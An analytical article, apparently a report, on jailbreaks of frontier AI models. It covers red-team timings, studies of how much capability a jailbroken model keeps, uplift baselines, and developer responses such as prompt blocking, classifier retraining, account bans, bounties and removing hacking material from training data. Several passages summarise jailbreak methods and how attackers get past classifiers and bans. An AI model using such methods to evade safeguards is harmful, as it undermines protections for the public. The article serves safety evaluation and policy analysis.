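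SecurityWeek also listed psychological manipulation among the subjects of Pliny's Fable 5 post. A model reaches Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. A screenshot of a model describing manipulative tactics does not show that the model can manipulate anyone.

Both known toxin examples come from Grok models, not from models made by the three companies in the first table. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces. It can be deadly but, unlike a virus, it can't spread from person to person. None of the launch-day posts whose content is known showed help with a pathogen. The safeguards may have worked, the posters may not have asked for such help, or they may have chosen not to publish the answers.

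### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for the rest

Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, reported that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He gave this 30-fold difference as one reason why system cards and posts on X seem to contradict each other. A developer can accurately report that its model is robust on biology even if someone posts an embarrassing answer on another subject the same day.

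Davies did not name the model. Both times are rough, but rounding can't explain such a large gap. He attributes the gap to companies deliberately investing in protecting a few subjects. The UK AI Security Institute adds that some monitoring models check for only one kind of misuse, which leaves much less protection against other kinds.

Some subjects are also harder to restrict without annoying ordinary users. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block a wide range of such requests with little effect on legitimate users. But nurses, novelists and worried parents all ask about illegal drugs, so a drug classifier as strict as the biology one would block many of them, and it would prevent much less harm.

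A developer that spread its effort evenly over every forbidden subject would therefore protect people badly. This justifies some unevenness, but it doesn't make 10 minutes good enough for the other subjects, where developers could make refusal training more robust without adding a strict classifier.

An easy jailbreak can also matter for the well-protected subjects. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals on drugs may also get past them on biology, leaving only the classifiers as protection. A screenshot of a drug recipe doesn't show whether the prompt also works on biology, so someone would have to test it there.

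### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* tried to measure this loss. Grading answers about weapons requires experts, and researchers usually have no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. *The Jailbreak Tax* avoided both problems by training or instructing Llama models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, including 1,000 on biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems. The researchers then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the models to answer.

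The jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*)/*B*, where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Leaving out refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the jailbreak works.

The tax varied widely. The worst attack, in which another model kept rewriting the request, reduced a Llama model's accuracy on the school maths problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Retraining the model to answer again lowered accuracy very little. Overriding the instruction to refuse did not lower it at all, which shows that the artificial refusals had not damaged the model.

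How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relationship to how much it reduced the model's ability, so a high attack success rate does not guarantee useful answers.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals by rewording maths problems to mention bombs and other alarming subjects. To rule out strange wording as the main reason for any errors, they rewrote the problems with unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only those the model could solve in that form. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

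In that study, larger Llama models lost about as much of their ability as smaller ones. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues found instead that Claude Opus 4.6 lost a much smaller share of its ability than the weaker Haiku 4.5. The attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 disguised the request in a code, which the stronger models were better at reading. The most damaging attack in the 2025 study rewrote the question, and even a very capable model can't recover a number lost in the rewriting.

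The ability a model retains after a jailbreak should matter more to an attacker than the share it loses. At its highest reasoning setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored better on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A new model impaired by a jailbreak can therefore still be more helpful than an older one.

The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. An attack on a hardened computer system is more like the questions that need more reasoning, and the 40% loss in the preliminary test on a longer task, mentioned earlier, is consistent with a larger loss on such work. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways.

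Developers may not be able to count on a jailbreak that gets past a classifier to ruin the answer. Some elaborate codes that often evaded the classifier also reduced the model's ability by about a third. But the strongest automated attack got at least 23 of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on each of three Claude models, while lowering the models' performance on the harmless benchmarks by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues did not grade the harmful answers, so the conclusion that those answers were good is based on the harmless questions.

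The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found also reduced models' accuracy only slightly. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. That seems right, since the developer can't choose which jailbreak an attacker uses.

### Public information and uplift

The developers' best answer to launch-day posts is that the content adds little to what people can already find. Anthropic made this argument about Pliny's screenshots. It also did so when it withdrew Fable 5, writing that the jailbreaks it had seen gave either harmless answers or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift".

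The argument is convincing for short, well-known recipes, and it also makes sense for trivial hacking examples. SecurityBrief UK reports that one of Anthropic's examples, a harmless database attack of a kind found in common tutorials, gets the lowest rating on the company's draft severity scale.

But uplift depends on the baseline, and the companies use different ones. In its High threshold for biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic compares a jailbreak with whatever attackers can use today, including other AI models. The term "Mythos-specific" reflects a similar comparison, because Anthropic had checked whether other public models could find the same flaws.

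Suppose five companies release models that each double a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Each model provides a lot of uplift compared with 2021 but none compared with the other four, so each company could truthfully say that jailbreaking its model added nothing. Google's approach also allows some of this reasoning, because Google considers whether similar models have weaker safeguards when it decides whether to release a model.

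Comparing a jailbroken model with today's tools is the right way to decide how urgently to fix the jailbreak. An older, fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added overall, and a developer that uses today's tools as the baseline for that judgment makes its models look safer than they are.

### The value of assembled help

Public information may still be hard to find, understand and organize. A good model can find and organize it for a user, explain the parts they don't understand, and help when something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute notes that models can take seconds to write a laboratory protocol suited to the reader's knowledge, while an expert needs several hours.

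The institute also tested this with non-experts, who used either frontier models or the internet alone to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's success rate would be about 54%, with a range from 41% to 66%.

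This is the best evidence against the simple form of the developers' argument, because the comparison group had the internet and still did worse. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. The institute scored protocols against a rubric and checked only some of them in a laboratory. It also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because more determined people used it more.

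The result applies to long procedures with many places to go wrong. It hardly applies to a Molotov cocktail, which takes little assembly. So the developers are probably right about most of the posted content, but their argument doesn't cover everything someone could obtain with the same jailbreak.

### What posters leave out

Posters also have good reasons to withhold their most dangerous results. NeuralTrust redacted even its Molotov cocktail instructions, and Pliny kept the universal technique of July 2026 private. Public posts are therefore a biased sample. If one jailbreak in 20 gave expert help with a weapon and nobody published those, the public record would show none of them, however many jailbreaks people found.

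This limits how much harmless posts can reassure a developer, but it doesn't prove that any particular poster has something worse. Pliny cited fear of further model bans as one reason for secrecy, which is not a claim about the content. Other posters may never have tried the dangerous subjects.

Private testing is more informative than launch-day posts because it can find serious jailbreaks that the posts would not reveal. The UK institute, for example, found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse and did not put the answers on X.

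### Promises about lesser harms

A developer can also break a promise without providing any uplift. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all concerned about less serious harms too, such as a petrol bomb attack. OpenAI says its safeguards address many harms below its "severe" level. Anthropic deals with harms short of catastrophe through its Usage Policy and other work. Google tracks a lower level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where the harm would be significant but not severe.

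Uplift is the wrong measure for some content. Anyone can write a racist insult without AI, but a company may still refuse to let its model write one, just as a printer may refuse a racist poster that another shop would print. A parent whose child got a drug recipe from a chatbot won't be reassured to hear that the recipe was already online.

However, a developer that promises to address a harm isn't promising that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. One success after hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of neglect. If ordinary users could get the same answer in 10 minutes, the complaint would be fair even if experts learned nothing new from it.

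### Evidence that would settle the argument

A controlled trial could test the claim about uplift. Researchers would randomly divide novices into three groups and give them all a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The first group could use the internet but no AI models, the second could also use AI models that were already public, and the third could use all of these plus the newly jailbroken model. Experts would grade the work without knowing which tools each novice had used.

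If the last two groups did equally well, the developer would be right that this jailbreak added nothing to today's tools. If both did much better than the internet group, the critics would be right that AI models together had made the task easier. Both claims could be true. With about 80 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. A large developer or a government institute could run such a trial, but not in time for launch day.

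*The Jailbreak Tax* proposes that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers could then compare a jailbroken model with an unrestricted one on harmful tasks that they can grade reliably, such as some in cybersecurity. They would no longer have to estimate how a jailbroken model would perform in real attacks from its answers to harmless exam questions. The researchers would need tight security, since a leaked copy of the unrestricted model would be more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks.

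A body such as the UK institute could test jailbreaks privately, as suggested earlier for Pliny's withheld technique. This would show what posters leave out, especially if experts also graded the answers.

Better reporting would be enough to settle the dispute about lesser harms. Developers could publish how long experts take to jailbreak the model and how often attacks succeed for each kind of content, including subjects without a dedicated classifier. If a system card had reported 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for everything else, readers would have known to expect the embarrassing post.

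## How developers respond

A developer can respond to a launch-day jailbreak by changing its safeguards, restricting the accounts of people who use it, or disputing what the jailbreaker's post shows. The developer can also pay people to report jailbreaks privately, reduce the dangerous material in its next model's training data, or say nothing.

| Response | How soon it works | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
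|---|---|---|---|
| Block the posted prompt | Hours or days | Stops people who copy it unchanged | Small changes may get past |
| Retrain a safeguard | Days or weeks | Stops many versions of a technique | More false alarms, and a different technique may still work |
| Restrict accounts | After repeated warning signs | Slows persistent attackers | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Pay finders | Weeks or months | Brings in serious jailbreaks privately | Secrecy puts off people who want credit |
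| Dispute the claim | Hours or days | Corrects a false or exaggerated claim | Leaves the safeguards as they were |
| Remove material from training | With the next model | Limits what any jailbreak can obtain | Also limits legitimate users |
| Say nothing | At once | Avoids drawing attention to the prompt | Users can't tell whether there is a fix |

### Blocking one prompt

Developers can block a posted prompt quickly because they already have the text. They can add a distinctive part of it to a filter without retraining the model or working out why the prompt works. Liu's original Bing Chat prompt stopped working within two days, and OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours.

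Blocking a public jailbreak prompt is a weak defense because other prompts can still exploit the same weakness. If a prompt contains ten phrases and an attacker could write each in five ways, it has nearly 10 million versions. A filter that looks for the original wording stops one of them. A broader rule, such as Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing Chat, can stop more than one prompt but affects every user.

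Even so, a quick block is useful. Many people who see a jailbreak on X will probably paste it in unchanged and give up if it fails. The block also gives the developer time to work on the underlying weakness.

### Retraining, and testing old jailbreaks again

Retraining can address the technique behind a prompt. A developer typically collects many versions of an attack, along with harmless requests that resemble it, and trains a classifier or the model itself to tell the two apart. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and deploy a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report.

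Retraining works best as a cycle. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one that ran from May to August 2025, during which OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks UK AISI found to improve its monitoring system and measure the improvement.

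A fix can be lost when the developer releases a new model. Classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity have to be trained separately for each model because patterns of activity differ, so repairing one model's classifier doesn't automatically protect the next. Refusals can also get worse between versions. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, the safety score fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 99.8% for Astra.

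Regression testing reruns old attacks against each new version to check whether they are still blocked. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI said it was testing whether all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods were still covered. The system card reports "no material regressions" on the historical jailbreaks that OpenAI evaluated. This result is slightly narrower, since it allows for minor regressions and for jailbreaks that OpenAI did not rerun.

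Astra could have passed the regression tests by learning to recognise the old prompts. OpenAI also tested systematic variations of those prompts and again found no working exploits, which is better evidence that it had fixed the underlying weaknesses. Regression tests can't find a new technique, but they can catch an old prompt that still works, like the DeepSeek one FAR.AI reported.

### Searching for new jailbreaks automatically

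To find new jailbreak techniques, OpenAI uses programs that generate attacks, observe the results and try again. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 29 days on 1,000 A100 chips. Some of the programs used reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model is rewarded when it succeeds and so learns which approaches work.

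OpenAI blocked the strongest jailbreak the search found. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, so a large search can miss weaknesses that skilled people find in hours.

The 200,000 hours reported for Astra cover only part of the work, and OpenAI says its attackers had become more efficient, so the figure does not show that OpenAI searched less. The number of new jailbreaks found in each additional 100,000 hours would be a better measure, because a decline would suggest that the attackers were running out of weaknesses they could find.

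### Restricting accounts

Developers can also act against the user instead of blocking individual prompts. OpenAI may watch a suspicious account more closely, block more of its requests, or ask the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals. In more serious cases it may remove access to advanced biology or hacking capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

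Bans are most useful against people who are still developing a jailbreak. According to OpenAI, by the end of the 2025 collaboration, developing AISI's universal jailbreaks for biology triggered many warnings. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off bans for the test. On the public service, the same work would probably have led to a ban.

A determined attacker can open another account after a ban. If a jailbreak took 200 flagged attempts to develop and OpenAI banned each account after ten, the attacker would need 20 accounts. That might stop a novice but not an organised criminal group. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak may need only one or two attempts, too few to trigger a ban.

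OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" because it can flag people doing valuable defensive work. Banning a well-known jailbreaker could also discourage others from reporting what they find, and it would not remove the jailbreak prompt from X. That may be why Pliny had received only warnings by 2024.

### Paying finders

A bounty gives people a reason to report a jailbreak to the developer first. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly offered money for universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects.

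| Programme | Scope | Payment | Secrecy | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier challenge, February 2025 | Eight levels | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak to pass them all, $10,000 for the first pass with different jailbreaks | Anthropic did not agree to publish the attacks | Four teams received $55,000 |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first team to use several prompts | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
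| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Five biology questions | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | A set biology challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement | None found |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, from July 2026 | Hacking jailbreaks | None stated | None stated | None found |

Anthropic's 2025 challenge, the one Pliny abandoned, has the best-documented results. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic learned of serious weaknesses in its classifiers for much less than a large automated search is likely to cost. A search that used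 700,000 A100 hours, for example, would cost just over $1 million at $1.50 an hour.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later programme with HackerOne, in which participants looked for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly. This is the best time to find one, because the developer can fix it before anyone outside the programme can use it.

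OpenAI has made its biology bounty more generous. In July 2026 it turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had already cut the number of questions a prompt had to answer from ten to five. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would clear all ten in 11% of attempts and all five in 33%.

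Participants in the GPT-5.5 programme had to keep their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications confidential. A winner would need OpenAI's permission to post even a redacted screenshot. The lack of published results could therefore mean either that nobody has won or that the winners can't say so.

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 accepts only hacking jailbreaks. Its general security bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead, with enough detail to reproduce them. If the researcher quoted by iGuRu.gr is right that Anthropic did not answer such emails, this is a poor alternative, because someone who gets no reply has more reason to post the jailbreak publicly.

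### Whether money can compete with credit

A professional tester has good reason to accept secrecy for $50,000, but for someone like Pliny the money has to make up for losing most of the benefits of a launch-day post. A post needs no application, can be about any subject, and may attract an audience the same day. A bounty applicant has to wait for approval and may earn nothing. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid in 2025 averaged $162 per participant.

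Most launch-day posts would not qualify for a biology bounty, because prompts that produce swearing or drug recipes are out of scope. The bounties are unlikely to reduce the number of posts much. But they reward severe jailbreaks, which often don't get more public attention than minor ones, so they may attract people who would otherwise have no reason to test the hardest safeguards.

Developers could make the bounties more attractive by letting finders take credit once a fix is in place. They could publish the finder's name, the model and the subject while keeping the prompt secret. This would have little downside and would give people who post jailbreaks something to show their audience. It would not satisfy Pliny, who wanted Anthropic to publish the actual attacks.

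Government testers need public credit less, and their private reports can get fast results. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. These were partly ordinary software flaws, which are usually easier to fix than a weakness in a model's training.

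### Disputing a claim or saying nothing

Disputing an exaggerated jailbreak claim can stop people from wrongly believing that a model's strongest safeguards have failed. That belief could lead customers to abandon the model or officials to restrict it. But if the claim is true, disputing it protects nobody, and a developer that turns out to be wrong will have trouble convincing people the next time.

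Outsiders could repeat Anthropic's comparison of the Amazon findings with eight weaker models, but they could not check its statement about which model wrote Pliny's examples, because that depended on private logs. Anthropic also had not confirmed whether the leaked system prompt in Pliny's post was genuine or complete, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

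A developer can reasonably say nothing about a trivial post, since a reply may draw more attention to the prompt. It can also fix a problem without announcing it, as OpenAI seems to have done with Kumar's GPT-4 prompts. Silence is harder to defend for a serious claim about a new model. SpaceXAI published no full analysis of Pliny's Grok 4.5 post in the first three days, so customers could not tell whether the company was investigating, had fixed the problem or did not think there was one.

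### Removing dangerous material from training

All these responses leave the model's knowledge in place. Moonshot instead tried to reduce what Kimi K3.1 Pro knew about cyberattacks by removing material about them from its training data. This suits an open-weight model because users can remove its refusals but would have to teach it anything it never learned.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still much better at hacking.

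There are two likely reasons. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) also notes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training. If so, it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking earlier. Removing the material before the first stage of training might do more, but the developer would have to train a new base model.

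Someone could also put the knowledge back by training the downloaded model on material about cyberattacks. A test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would show how long the 9.5-point reduction lasts under such training.

Removing material also affects defenders, and the developer can't make an exception for them in the same model. A closed developer can instead keep the capability and use classifiers to reserve it for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

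### What ordinary users pay

Stricter safeguards interrupt more legitimate work. OpenAI says the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. It expected the new safeguards to cause trouble for harmless users, so it let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. For Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might stop long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking.

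Safeguards most hinder security professionals, who often need to write a small demonstration of an attack to confirm that a flaw is real. On OpenAI's test of such tasks, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders. OpenAI at first gave only a limited set of organisations access to Daybreak Blue, so other defenders had to use a weaker model or do the work themselves.

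Anthropic made the downside of safeguards harder to see when it gave Fable 5 a hidden one that weakened the model's answers about frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and some AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also objected.

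Hiding a safeguard has a security benefit. An attacker who sees a block knows the prompt failed, which helps them improve the next one. If the answer is just weak, they can't easily tell whether the safeguard intervened or the model did badly. But honest users can't tell either, so a researcher could spend days on a bad suggestion. The small share of affected traffic did little to reassure people in AI research, because any disappointing answer could have been one of the 300.

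Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. It warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Making the safeguard visible was the better choice, because a user who knows about a false alarm can rephrase the request, complain or switch to another model.

The biology safeguards were always visible, but they blocked so much that they became a running joke. Anthropic had said at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false alarms later. On 7 August, about two months after the release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Users could get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork far more often.

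In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules that determine which content the classifier allows. The new rules still block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic had found in tests that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift", so it had good reason to block content broadly at first.

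The 85% figure counts only fallbacks, so it doesn't show whether more dangerous requests now get through. People who attacked Fable 5 on launch day faced stricter biology safeguards than people who tried in the autumn. When a developer starts strict and loosens later, testers need to repeat their attacks after each major change, because a good result from launch week may no longer apply.

### How much to say about a bypass

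Publishing details of a jailbreak helps other developers look for the same weakness and lets outsiders check whether a fix works. But it also gives attackers a method, or at least a hint. OpenAI handles this by publishing a summary of its safeguards report that omits details that might help attackers. It has also shared sensitive biological scenarios with selected outside experts.

A developer can usually disclose the result without the method, as AISI does, and say whether a fix is in place. An attacker then learns only that a weakness existed, which developers already admit is likely for any model.

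Once a jailbreak prompt is public, the model's developer has much less reason for secrecy. Attackers already have the prompt, so refusing to discuss it mainly keeps customers uninformed. The developer should at least tell them whether the prompt still works. But announcing a fix too early can backfire if someone gets past it the same day by changing a few words.

The hardest case is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A developer that fixes the weakness in its own model and then publishes the jailbreak may expose the other companies' users. It should tell those companies first and give them time to make their own fixes. Waiting helps much less with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
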